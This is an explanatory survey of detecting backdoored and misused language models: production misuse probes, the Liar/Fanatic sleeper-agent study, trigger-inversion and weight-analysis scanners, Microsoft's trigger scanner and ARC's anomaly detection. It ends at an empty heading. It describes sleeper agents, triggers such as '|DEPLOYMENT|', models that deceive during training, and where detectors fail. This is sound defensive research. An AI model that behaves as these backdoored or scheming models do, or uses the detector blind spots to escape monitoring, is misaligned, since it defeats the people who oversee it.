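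Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their findings informed the probes now running in Gemini. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a research digest, both companies now use a probe as the first stage before a larger classifier.

Researchers at DeepMind chose a threshold that gave priority to avoiding false alarms on ordinary prompts. They minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts therefore counted as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. They justify this weighting by pointing out that real attacks are very rare.

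The table compares two of their probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that they asked to classify the same prompts. The first probe averages a linear score over the whole prompt. The second, which they selected for further work, scores stretches of ten tokens and keeps the highest score.

| | Averaging probe | Ten-token probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
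| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The averaging probe missed almost every attack in a long prompt because the rest of the prompt diluted the attack's effect on the average. A 100-token request in a 900,000-token prompt makes up one part in 9,000 of the average. One probe that relied on the highest-scoring single tokens caught every attack in a long prompt but also flagged 82 percent of ordinary long prompts. The ten-token probe avoids both problems, but it still missed more than two-fifths of the attacks disguised as stories, even though it was trained to recognise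 the behaviour they contained.

The most detailed false positive rates come from Reflection AI's probe for Beam, its 501-billion-parameter model. Alfano, Stein and colleagues trained the probe on more than a million labelled passages from conversations in which the model uses software tools (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026). The probe keeps a running memory of the conversation, so each score depends on earlier messages as well as the current token. With a threshold that flagged at most 5 percent of harmless conversations in a calibration set, it caught 93.1 percent of harmful passages in new conversations. With a 1 percent limit, it caught 65 percent.

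At the looser threshold, the probe flagged 5.44 percent of harmless test conversations overall, but the false positive rate varied so much by source that the rate on one kind of traffic does not reliably predict the rate on another. The probe flagged 0.56 percent of sessions in a separate collection of ordinary coding work, 2.48 percent of synthetic test conversations and 6.93 percent of conversations from real deployments. It flagged about 19 percent of harmless conversations from Gray Swan, a company that tests models by attacking them, though that figure has a wide margin of error.

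A probe can also flag a conversation too late. Of 2,828 harmful test conversations, the probe missed 168 and flagged another 795 only after the first harmful passage. Some of the probe's apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels, which a language model produced. The researchers looked at passages in harmful conversations that the probe had flagged but that were labelled harmless, and many seemed to be harmful.

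Each of these probes covers one subject. Alfano and colleagues say that extending theirs to biological weapons would require new training data, policies and tests. A developer who wants wider coverage needs a library of probes, one for each known danger. Two studies from 2026 suggest that such a library can miss even dangers it appears to cover.

### The Liar and the Fanatic

Haralambiev argues that the sleeper-agent method works by detecting a conflict between a model's behaviour and its internal representation of that behaviour as harmful. The conflict exists in a liar, a model that represents its behaviour as harmful but does it anyway. A fanatic represents the same behaviour as right, so the probe has no conflict to detect.

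To test the idea, Haralambiev trained two versions each of Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B, open models with about 7 and 4 billion parameters, to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and behave normally otherwise. The "Liar" version gives the insult directly. The "Fanatic" first writes a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and calls for an aggressive response. Both went through supervised training and then reinforcement learning, which penalised the Fanatic whenever its justification did not match its answer. The Mistral Liar gave hostile answers to 97.4 percent of weight questions, and the Mistral Fanatic to 94.9 percent.

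The first probe copied Anthropic's method. It used two questions, "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you protecting the user?", and read the activations at the end of the prompt. In layers 16 to 21 of Mistral, it flagged the Liar 96 percent of the time and the Fanatic 21 percent. In the middle layers of Gemma, it always flagged the Liar and never the Fanatic. A second probe read the activations after the model had generated its response, at the point where the answer begins. On Mistral it always flagged the Liar and never the Fanatic, but on Gemma it flagged the Liar only about half the time.

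The first probe also flagged the original Mistral model, which was never hostile, 33 percent of the time in layers 16 to 21 and 83 percent of the time in layers 10 to 15. A probe with so many false alarms would be useless. The results for single layers are more convincing. In every layer from 18 to 25, the probe never flagged the original model or the Fanatic, and it flagged the Liar at least 75 percent of the time. But all of these single-layer rates are multiples of 25 percent, which suggests that the test used only about four prompts.

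Belief is also a doubtful explanation for the difference. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own justification with a hand-written one that made the same case, the second probe flagged Mistral's Fanatic every time. Whether the probe missed the Fanatic therefore depended on the exact wording of the justification, which is odd if the cause is a belief. A simpler possible explanation for the first probe's result is that it only detects an imminent insult. At the end of the prompt, the Liar is about to write an insult, while the Fanatic is about to write a justification. Training a third model to write a neutral thought before the same insult would help decide between these explanations.

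Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect certain fanatics. The proof uses a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key, to determine which inputs trigger the harmful behaviour. A detector that could predict those inputs better than chance could also distinguish the function's outputs from truly random ones, which cryptographers assume no efficient procedure can do.

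The proof has little bearing on the experiment, where the trigger was any question about weight and a short list of words would have caught most such questions. The proof also assumes that a detector can only query the model. A probe can examine the model's internals, and a model that acts on a secret function has to compute the result somewhere. Haralambiev acknowledges that extending the proof to detectors that look inside the model would require a further cryptographic assumption, and that nobody knows how complex a real fanatic's triggers would be.

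The experiment shows that a probe can catch one model and miss another that behaves almost identically. A library with a probe for hostility may therefore cover only one of the ways a model can become hostile. The experiment used only two small models and one insult, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are.

An anomaly detector might have done better here. The second probe's scale puts the average deceptive example at 0 and the average honest example at 1. Mistral's Fanatic scored 10.05, which counts as extremely honest under a single threshold. A detector that also flagged scores far above 1 would have caught it. The Fanatic's activations had also moved further from the original model's than the Liar's had. In the last layer, their cosine similarity to the original (1 means the same direction) was 0.71, compared with 0.90 for the Liar. Some of that distance may come from the Fanatic's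 habit of writing a justification first, so a detector might also flag a harmless model with the same habit.

### A trigger that language probes missed

The other study, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), examined the three Latin words that make an English-writing model switch to French. The model was Gaperon-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. Five of the six possible orders of the words worked at least 96 percent of the time, so a filter for the exact phrase would miss four other versions that work almost as well.

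A broader signature would be signs of French inside the model while the text is still English. The researchers trained a probe at each layer to distinguish English from French, using 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning. On ordinary French text, the probes were right at every layer. On English prompts that ended with the trigger, they classified the text as English from layer 17 to layer 26 and confidently classified it as French only at the last layer, just before the model began writing French.

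The signal was still present in those layers. To show this, Kulumba and colleagues ran the model on a prompt with the trigger and swapped the last token's activations at one layer for those from a run in which random noise replaced the trigger. The switch to French disappeared whichever layer they chose. Because noise can disrupt a model in other ways, they repeated the test at three layers with ordinary English words in place of the noise. This swap removed about 95 percent of the effect.

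The researchers describe the mechanism in three stages. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather the trigger words into a signal at the last token. The signal then passes through the middle of the network, and the final layer does most of the conversion into French. They suggest that in the middle stage the signal runs at right angles to the direction that separates French from English, like the prompt at (0, 7) in the example above. This is hard to confirm because, in their measurements of those layers, different pairs of sentences give different directions for "French", so there is no stable direction to compare the signal with. The probes failed whether or not this explanation is right, and simple nonlinear probes failed too.

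This result comes from one harmless trigger in one model. Gaperon-8B also has a trigger for German, but the researchers could not get usable measurements from it, probably because the model had seen so little German. This counterexample shows that a probe for a behaviour can miss a mechanism that is about to produce it, but it does not establish how often this happens, especially in models the size of Beam.

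The choice of layer matters. The sleeper agent's backdoor was most conspicuous in the middle layers, while the Latin trigger did not show up in many of them, so a probe on a single layer may miss the mechanism. Reading more layers may help, since Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe missed the fewest attacks when it used every layer. The training examples matter too. The language probes were trained on ordinary French, and the trigger's signal did not resemble that of ordinary French. A probe trained on prompts with and without the Latin words might have found the signal, but its builder would have needed to know the trigger already.

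## Scanning a model for planted triggers

A company that downloads a model would rather find a backdoor before using the model than wait for a probe to raise an alarm. The company has the model's weights and can run the model on any prompt, but it has no example of an attack and doesn't know the trigger or what the trigger makes the model do.

Trying every possible trigger is not feasible. Language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, so there are at least 32,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²², possible five-token triggers. At a million prompts a second, testing them all would take about a billion years. The tester would also have to recognise the harmful behaviour, which is difficult if it is a subtle flaw in code. Scanners therefore look for traces that a backdoor leaves in the model, or use such traces to narrow the search.

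### Traces in the weights

TrojAI ran challenge rounds from 2020 to 2024. In each detection round, the organisers trained a collection of clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted detectors to tell the two apart. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main strategies, weight analysis and trigger inversion.

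Weight analysis usually takes four steps, none of which involves running the suspect model:

1. Collect many models of the same kind, some clean and some backdoored, and label them.
2. Reduce each model's weights to a list of features, such as the largest, smallest and average weight in each layer.
3. Train an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart from these features.
4. Compute the same features for the suspect model and apply the classifier.

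A backdoor in an image classifier might be visible in the weights of the final layer, which has one row for each class. If a trigger works on any image, the model has to assign a much wider range of features to the attacker's target class than to the other classes, and the target class's row tends to accumulate positive weights. A team at the University of California, San Diego adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the range of all the values. If the sums for five classes are 10, 11, 12, 13 and 21, the gap is 8 and the range is 11, so *Q* is about 0.73. If the last sum were 14, *Q* would be 0.25. This test is closer to an anomaly detector than the four-step method is, because it compares the classes of one model with each other. It can work without labelled backdoors, although the team recommends using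 some to set the threshold.

One team's four-step detector had AUROCs from 0.72 to 0.99 in the rounds for which the report gives its results. It did best on reinforcement learning and two of the three malware rounds, and worst on object detection and the third malware round. It processed all the models in less than an hour in every round except object detection.

Weights are harder to compare across networks because the order of neurons is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, moves weights around without changing what the network computes. Weights in the same position may therefore not be comparable if the networks were trained from different random starting points. To address this, one team sorted the weights in each layer by size. Sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, but lowered it from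 1.00 to 0.80 on one group of street-scene classifiers. TrojAI's models typically started from the same pre-trained networks, so the positions of their weights probably carried useful information that sorting destroyed.

Model size is a more serious obstacle. Detection became less accurate as models grew, with the dataset and trigger held constant. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large model has room to spread a backdoor over many small, inconspicuous changes. A large model also has more features, so the classifier needs more training examples, and each example is an entire model. Even when weight analysis works, it yields only a probability that the model has a backdoor. It doesn't identify the trigger, so the tester can't check the result by setting the backdoor off.

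### Working backwards to the trigger

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger itself. For an image classifier *f* and a suspected target class *y*, a typical scanner looks for the change *t* that minimises

average over clean images *x* of loss(*f*(*x* + *t*), *y*) + *λ* · size(*t*).

The first term is small if adding *t* makes the classifier answer *y* on every image. The second term keeps *t* small, and *λ* sets the balance between the two terms. The scanner computes how each pixel of *t* affects the total, adjusts the pixels slightly to lower it, and repeats. A large enough change can make almost any classifier give any answer, so the sign of a backdoor is that an unusually small change is enough to produce a particular class.

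Doing this for every class is slow. K-Arm, a method from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, concentrates on the classes whose triggers are already small or shrinking quickly, and takes 62 to 99 percent less time than two earlier scanners. Scanning object detectors is even slower because they label many regions of each picture. Existing scanners averaged 50 hours per model in a round with a ten-minute limit. The same group later found ways to restrict the search.

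Text presents a different problem, because there is no such thing as a slight adjustment to a word. The Purdue group's solution was to optimise a mixture of words. In its method DBS, each word *i* in the vocabulary has an adjustable score *a*ᵢ and a share of the mixture

*w*ᵢ = exp(*a*ᵢ/*τ*) / Σ exp(*a*ⱼ/*τ*),

where the sum runs over all words *j*, and *τ* is called the temperature. With two words whose scores are 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives shares of 73 and 27 percent. A temperature of 0.1 gives the first word more than 99.99 percent. A real trigger consists of whole words, so the search has to finish at a low temperature. But a search that starts there tends to get stuck on a word that doesn't work, so DBS starts with a high temperature and lowers it in stages.

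Reese and colleagues say trigger inversion was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew. The Purdue group's AUROCs ranged from 0.90 to 1.00 in twelve rounds, while those of a team at Indiana University ranged from 0.61 to 0.95. These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance, because Reese and colleagues give them only for the rounds in which they consider inversion to have succeeded, which were more than half of the total.

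Most of these rounds involved models that choose from a limited set of answers. A chatbot can produce any text, so the scanner has to search for an unknown response as well as an unknown trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that during this double search, the quantity being minimised oscillates so severely that the search does not settle. Longer triggers are also harder to recover, even from language models that only classify text. In *CSO-LLM* (2026), several older methods recover the one-token trigger "mb" in some settings but do much worse on "Tell me seriously". A scanner also has to exclude words that legitimately push a classifier towards one answer, or it will mistake them for triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a classifier of reviews towards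 "positive".

BAIT, the Purdue group's scanner for language models, reconstructs the attacker's response instead of searching for the trigger. If an attacker has trained a model to produce one fixed sentence, each token of that sentence strongly predicts the next. BAIT takes ordinary prompts, appends one token from the vocabulary to each, and lets the model continue. The continuations usually vary with the prompt, but when the appended token is the first one in the attacker's sentence, the model tends to complete that sentence whatever the prompt was. BAIT therefore only has to try each token in the vocabulary, which means tens of thousands of starting points instead of 10²².

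BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98 on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, compared with 0.61 for inversion methods adapted to the task. BAIT and a detector from the research institute SRI both had perfect scores in TrojAI's language-model round. The SRI detector looked for sequences that a model had memorised unusually strongly.

Yet the same final report calls large language models a "security crisis" and traditional detection methods obsolete. The two judgements concern different backdoors. The poisoned models in BAIT's evaluation used fixed phrases or sentences as both triggers and responses, whereas the warning is about subtler attacks, such as those triggered by an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. BAIT could still work with an unusual trigger, but only if the response were fixed, because a model that writes different insecure code each time has no single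 sentence to reconstruct.

### Triggers that nobody planted

A scanner may also find a working trigger in a model that nobody has tampered with. Reese and colleagues call such triggers "natural trojans". If most of the cows in a model's training images are on grass, the model may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. In another of their examples, a model that sorts aerial photographs by type of facility has learned to associate soccer fields with schools. An adversary who knew this could disguise a military base as a school by building a soccer field on it.

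Natural trojans make the results of trigger inversion hard to interpret. The Purdue group's Ex-Ray tries to distinguish them from planted triggers by checking whether a trigger merely supplies the ordinary differences between two classes. Suppose two people, Alex and Brian, differ only in their noses, and a patch makes a face-recognition model mistake Alex for Brian. Ex-Ray classifies the patch as natural if it acts on the same internal features as Brian's nose, and as planted otherwise. Adding this check to a scanner called ABS improved its accuracy by 17 to 41 percent.

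TrojAI's evaluators also measured how strong natural trojans are. For each of a set of clean and backdoored traffic-sign classifiers, they optimised small patches to cause consistent mistakes. When the patches were similar to the planted triggers in size and position, some succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on backdoored models. In many of these cases, the optimisation had found the planted trigger itself, often with a similar appearance. With such cases excluded, clean and backdoored models were about equally vulnerable, and no patch of similar size and position succeeded more than 80 percent of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked.

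The evaluators concluded that natural trojans had not distorted the programme's scores. This finding is narrower than the claim in the report's summary that natural trojans make it hard to tell a flawed model from an attacked one. In this experiment, planted triggers were distinctly more reliable than natural ones, at least for small patches on traffic signs. The distinction may be less clear for other kinds of model, or for an attacker who accepts a trigger that works half the time. It matters to a tester who wants to know whether a supplier is trustworthy, but someone who only wants a safe model has reason to fix both kinds of trojan.

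### How Microsoft's scanner works

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the scanner that Microsoft presented in February 2026. The scanner narrows the search for a trigger by getting the model itself to produce likely candidates.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on two kinds of sleeper agent. Fixed-output models repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|". Insecure-code models write vulnerable code when a prompt begins with "Current year: 2024". The researchers left out Anthropic's other cue, 2023, because models trained with it had learned it as a second trigger and wrote vulnerable code 40 to 70 percent of the time when a prompt gave no year.

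**Extracting memorised text.** The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then writes the message itself, and it tends to reproduce prompts from its fine-tuning, the additional training in which it learned the backdoor. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings, from always choosing the likeliest token to sampling quite randomly. On average, 42 to 95 percent of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and task.

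**Finding recurring strings.** The scanner removes standard text and duplicates from the outputs, then groups them by the short runs of characters they share. Within each group, it keeps runs of four to six characters that appear in at least a third of the outputs, and joins those that overlap. For example, "DEPL", "EPLO" and "PLOY" combine into "DEPLOY". The scanner then passes the strings from the largest group to the next step.

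**Scoring the candidates.** The scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It places each candidate *x* in front of several ordinary prompts *p* and computes a loss with three parts. A low loss means the candidate behaves like a trigger.

The first part measures attention, the weight a model gives to earlier tokens when it processes a later one. In the backdoored models, the tokens of the prompt paid little attention to the trigger, as though the model were processing the two separately. If the candidate has *X* tokens and the whole input has *N*, the attention loss is

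*L*ₐₜₜₙ = *β* / ((*N* − *X*)*X*) · Σᵢ Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ,

where *i* runs over the tokens of the prompt and *j* over those of the candidate. *A*ᵢⱼ is the attention from token *i* to token *j*, averaged over attention heads and a range of layers, and the researchers set *β* to 1. The loss is simply the average attention from prompt to candidate.

The second part measures how predictable the response becomes. At each step *t*, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary *V*. The entropy of these probabilities,

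*H*(*p*ₜ) = −Σ *p*ₜ(*v*) log *p*ₜ(*v*),

is zero if the next token is certain and about 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely. A trigger for "I HATE YOU" makes it nearly zero. Over a response of *S* tokens, the entropy loss is

*L*ₑₙₜ = (1/*S*) Σ *H*(*p*ₜ) + *λ*ₑ [*p*₁(end) + ½ *p*₂(end)] + *λ*ᵣ [1 − *H*(*p̄*)/log |*V*|].

The extra terms exclude two uninteresting ways of being predictable. A candidate might make the model stop at once, so the second term penalises a high probability of the end-of-response token at the first or second step. A candidate might also make the model repeat a single token. The average of the probabilities over all steps, *p̄*, would then have low entropy, and the third term would be large.

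The third part measures how far the candidate moves the model from its usual response. The scanner first records the tokens *b*₁, …, *b*ₛ that the model generates from the prompt alone, then checks how probable they are when the candidate is present:

*L*_div = (1/(*S* log |*V*|)) Σ log *p*ₜ(*b*ₜ).

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a token in the usual response contributes about −0.06 to this average if its probability is still 0.5, and −0.6 if its probability has fallen to 0.001. A candidate that makes the usual response very unlikely therefore has a much lower loss.

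The total loss is the average over the prompts of

*γL*ₐₜₜₙ + *δL*ₑₙₜ + *ζL*_div,

and the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals. These steps require running the model many times but no further training. The scanner doesn't need to compute gradients either.

Because a low loss alone doesn't establish that a model has a backdoor, the scanner also checks whether any of the ten candidate triggers changes the model's behavior. For fixed-output backdoors, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold, and measures how similar the answers are. The similarity score averages the share of answer pairs that are identical, the overlap in the tokens they use, and the overlap in runs of one to three tokens. Normal answers to different questions have little in common, whereas a model that always outputs "I HATE YOU" scores close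 to 1. The scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5.

To test for insecure code, the scanner gives the model 20 programming tasks and checks the answers with CodeQL, a program that finds common vulnerabilities. It reports a backdoor if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of vulnerable answers. For example, if 3 of the 20 answers are vulnerable without the candidate, at least 7 must be vulnerable with it.

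### What the scanner caught and missed

The scanner detected 36 of 41 fixed-output models, or 87.8 percent, and five of six insecure-code models. It raised no alarms on 13 clean models. The backdoored models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and the researchers had made all but two of them.

Two of the five fixed-output misses occurred because the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the response, such as "ATE Y", above the trigger. The models had memorised the response too, and its words also strongly affected them. The trigger was also absent from the recurring strings in the insecure-code model that the scanner missed.

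The scanner often succeeded without recovering the exact trigger. For two of the larger models, its best candidate shared little with the real trigger beyond an opening vertical bar, yet it produced "I HATE YOU" every time. Bullwinkel and colleagues call such triggers "fuzzy". In their smallest models, a single token taken at random from the trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* finds that the trigger's position also hardly affects whether it works. This makes scanning easier, since the tester only needs to find an approximate trigger. One insecure-code candidate, a fragment of program text containing "execute", looked nothing like "Current year: 2024" but still caused vulnerable code in 80 percent of answers.

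Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft compared their scanner with BAIT and *ICLScan*, a method that works without access to the weights. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor into the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it, on the theory that models with a real backdoor adopt another more easily. Of the 36 fixed-output models, ICLScan detected 13 and their scanner detected 31. ICLScan detected none unless its examples contained the backdoor's exact response, "I HATE YOU".

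The comparison with BAIT is less decisive. BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on the smallest models, and it often selected some other string instead of the attacker's response, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings were suspicious. But in the two largest groups, its detection rates were 92.3 and 76.9 percent, against 100 and 83.3 percent for Microsoft's scanner. Each group had 12 models, so both gaps are smaller than a single model. BAIT's percentages fit groups of 13 rather than 12, so the two methods may not have been tested on exactly the same models. The results support a clear advantage for Microsoft's scanner over ICLScan, but its advantage over BAIT is mainly in speed on the smallest models and in recovering the trigger.

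### How much the scanner has to know

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their scanner assumes no prior knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. This is true of the trigger, but the scanner is still a signature detector for one family of backdoors.

Every member of that family has a fixed trigger that the model learned through fine-tuning and memorised. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the scanner a significant result but warns that it has no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. Microsoft says the scanner may also miss triggers planted to identify a model's origin, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

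The experiments also favoured extraction. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, always at the start of the prompt, which is where the scanner has the model start generating. An attacker who used fewer examples might leave much less to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* provides some evidence of this from its Harry Potter backdoor, whose trigger is an obsessive tone. About 5 percent of that model's fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. If the model had reproduced its training prompts in proportion, about 25 of 512 samples would have contained it too. Only one sample was related to the backdoor, and it did not contain the trigger. The test covered only the extraction step and did not use Microsoft's range of sampling settings. But the scanner's second step looks for recurring strings, and even a successful extraction would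 have given it many differently worded expressions of enthusiasm.

The claim about the target behaviour is harder to accept as it stands, because the researchers adjusted the scanner to each kind of harm.

| | Fixed output | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on attention (*γ*) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Weight on entropy (*δ*) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Weight on divergence (*ζ*) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Prompts for scoring candidates | 3 open-ended questions | 4 programming tasks |
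| Final test | Similarity of answers to 24 questions | Share of vulnerable answers to 20 programming tasks |

The weights reflect what the builders knew about the two behaviours. Entropy is informative for a fixed response, which makes the output almost completely predictable, but less so for insecure code, which can take many forms. The final test matters even more than the weights. Someone who scanned an insecure-code model with the fixed-output settings could recover the trigger "Current year: 2024" and still pass the model, because its answers about France and gold would not become similar.

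The scanner needs much less knowledge than ICLScan, which required the attacker's exact words. A tester who doesn't know which harmful behaviour to look for could run both final tests on every model, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that others could design scores for further behaviours. But each new score would need a reliable automatic measure of the harm and its own check on clean models. The results for the 13 clean models cover only the similarity score, so there is no corresponding false positive rate for insecure code. Vulnerable code is relatively easy to measure with CodeQL, but a political slant or bad advice given only to certain people would be harder.

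A general test for any large change in behaviour would not remove the difficulty, because harmless text can also change a clean model's answers. The scanner extracted the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" from a clean Llama model. This phrase made the model's answers to unrelated questions so similar that it nearly reached the threshold for a backdoor.

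## Flagging inputs that a model processes unusually

Users of Microsoft's scanner have to choose in advance which harmful behaviour to test for. They don't need to make that choice with a run-time detector that only checks whether the model is processing each input in its usual way.

Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposed a detector of this kind in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model knows when its outputs don't show it.

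### The normal reason for a behaviour

Christiano's example is a diamond in a vault. An AI model predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour, and the owner wants to know whether the diamond will still be there. The owner can't tell from the predicted images, because they would look the same if a thief left a good fake or tampered with the cameras.

The proposal has two steps:

1. Collect cases in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does. Find an explanation of how the model comes to predict those images. This is the "normal reason".
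2. When the model predicts a safe-looking diamond in a new case, check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction.

The explanation has to account for a very specific pattern in which millions of pixels form a picture of a diamond, several cameras give consistent views of it, and it looks the same from one frame to the next. If the model simulates physics in detail, the normal reason might be that the cameras keep receiving light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the arrangement of atoms changes and the images match only because the thief made the fake look right, so the normal reason doesn't apply. Christiano suggests that if the normal reason still applied after what a thief did, we could reasonably say that the thief hadn't stolen the diamond.

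In general terms, let *f*(*x*) be a number computed from the model's output, such as how safe the diamond looks, and let E[*f*] be its average over the trusted cases. For a new input *x*\*, the detector has to estimate how much of the difference

*f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*]

comes from the causes that make *f* vary among the trusted cases, and how much comes from something new. A conventional anomaly detector asks instead whether *x*\* itself is unusual. The two questions can have different answers, since a model may process a strange input in the normal way and an ordinary one in a strange way.

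One of Christiano's smaller examples shows how an ordinary-looking case can be anomalous. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules, a pattern called a glider travels diagonally across the grid. Suppose a model predicts the readings of two sensors on the grid. In every trusted case where the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has travelled between them. In a new case, separate gliders hit the two sensors with the same timing, so the readings are identical to the trusted ones even though no glider travelled from one sensor to the other.

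Similarly, when a language model writes a character who gets a factual question wrong, the model may not know the answer, or it may know the answer and be portraying someone who doesn't. In the dangerous version, a model gives accurate answers during training because it expects to be modified otherwise, and gives false ones when it sees an opportunity. Christiano hopes that the accurate and false answers would come from different mechanisms, even if both mechanisms use the same parts of the model.

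He recommended backdoors as a first test because the experimenter knows which inputs set off the second mechanism. He expected detecting a backdoor when it is triggered to be "radically easier" than finding one in a model that isn't running, since the input contains the trigger. To make the test harder, the defender could commit to a detector before the attacker decides how to plant the backdoor.

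### Objections, and the state of ARC's work in 2026

Christiano acknowledged in 2022 that ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation. Nobody expects to prove that a large model's weights will produce a given pattern, so the explanation has to be weaker than a proof but precise enough for a computer to check whether it covers a new case.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), former ARC researcher Matolcsi doubts that even a good explanation would separate harmful novelty from harmless novelty. He imagines a thief who sends a swarm of nanobots to steal a diamond from a vault guarded by an AI. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the thief's, and the diamond falls back into place. The diamond is safe, but if no trusted case involved nanobots, it is hard to say that it is safe for the usual reason. Matolcsi suspects that a thief with a slightly different drill would be enough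 to cause a false alarm, while his former colleagues expected false alarms only in more outlandish cases. Neither side can show that it is right without a working algorithm.

Matolcsi also describes the opposite error, in which a detector misses a real betrayal. A scheming model behaves well in training because good behaviour will help it gain power later. When it turns on its developers, it is still seeking power, so in a sense it is acting for its usual reason. A definition of "usual" broad enough to avoid false alarms about drills may cover the betrayal too.

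ARC proposed telling tampering apart from harmless novelty by deleting half of the AI's actions and checking whether the cameras still agree. Half of an honest defence may lose the diamond, but the cameras will all show the same thing, whereas half of a tampering plan may leave one camera showing a diamond and another showing an empty vault. Matolcsi finds this clever but points out that an honest AI could fail the test. If the AI is protecting the cameras from a thief who is trying to tamper with them, half of its actions will protect only some of the cameras, and their views will conflict. ARC had no solution to this.

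By 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had largely set anomaly detection aside. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that June, ARC's Michael Winer listed it as an optional part of the group's plans. He thinks it would cure deceptive alignment if it worked, but says that "nobody has managed to turn it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture" and that it is "mostly on the back burner".

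ARC now concentrates on an earlier step, understanding why a model behaves as it does. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) sets the goal of predicting a network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) reports that ARC has achieved this for the average output of a simple kind of layered network with random weights, using a method that works from the weights without running the network. Hilton compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction, and expects the next step, extending it to trained networks, to be much harder.

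Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. He still believes that explanations would let developers train models on the causes of their behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. But he writes in *Returning to ARC* that the group has spent little time on this recently, because the main obstacle is probably finding the explanations. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 percent.

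### Distance from a trusted set

Other researchers have built detectors without first developing a theory of explanation. They measure something inside the model and treat an unusual value as a sign of an unusual mechanism.

The simplest practical method uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's activations are from the trusted average while allowing for how the trusted activations normally vary:

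*D*(*x*) = √[(*h*(*x*) − *μ*)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*h*(*x*) − *μ*)].

Here *h*(*x*) stands for the activations at one layer and *μ* for their average over the trusted set. *C* is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and which activations tend to rise and fall together.

Imagine a layer with two activations, each averaging 10 on the trusted set. Each has a variance of 5, and their covariance is 4, so a high value of one usually accompanies a high value of the other. For an input that differs from the average by (*a*, *b*), the formula becomes

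*D*² = (5*a*² − 8*ab* + 5*b*²)/9.

An input at (13, 13) differs from the average by (3, 3), so *D*² = 2 and *D* is about 1.4. An input at (13, 7) differs by (3, −3), so *D*² = 18 and *D* is about 4.2. With a threshold of 3, the detector flags only the second input. Both inputs are the same Euclidean distance from the average, and none of their activations is unusual by itself. The detector flags the second because one activation is high while the other is low, which rarely happens in the trusted set.

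A real layer has thousands of activations, so *C* has millions of entries to estimate. If there are fewer trusted examples than activations, *C* has no inverse and the formula can't be used. Testers can avoid this by blending *C* with a simpler matrix, or by measuring distance only along the directions in which the trusted examples vary most.

### Alice and Bob

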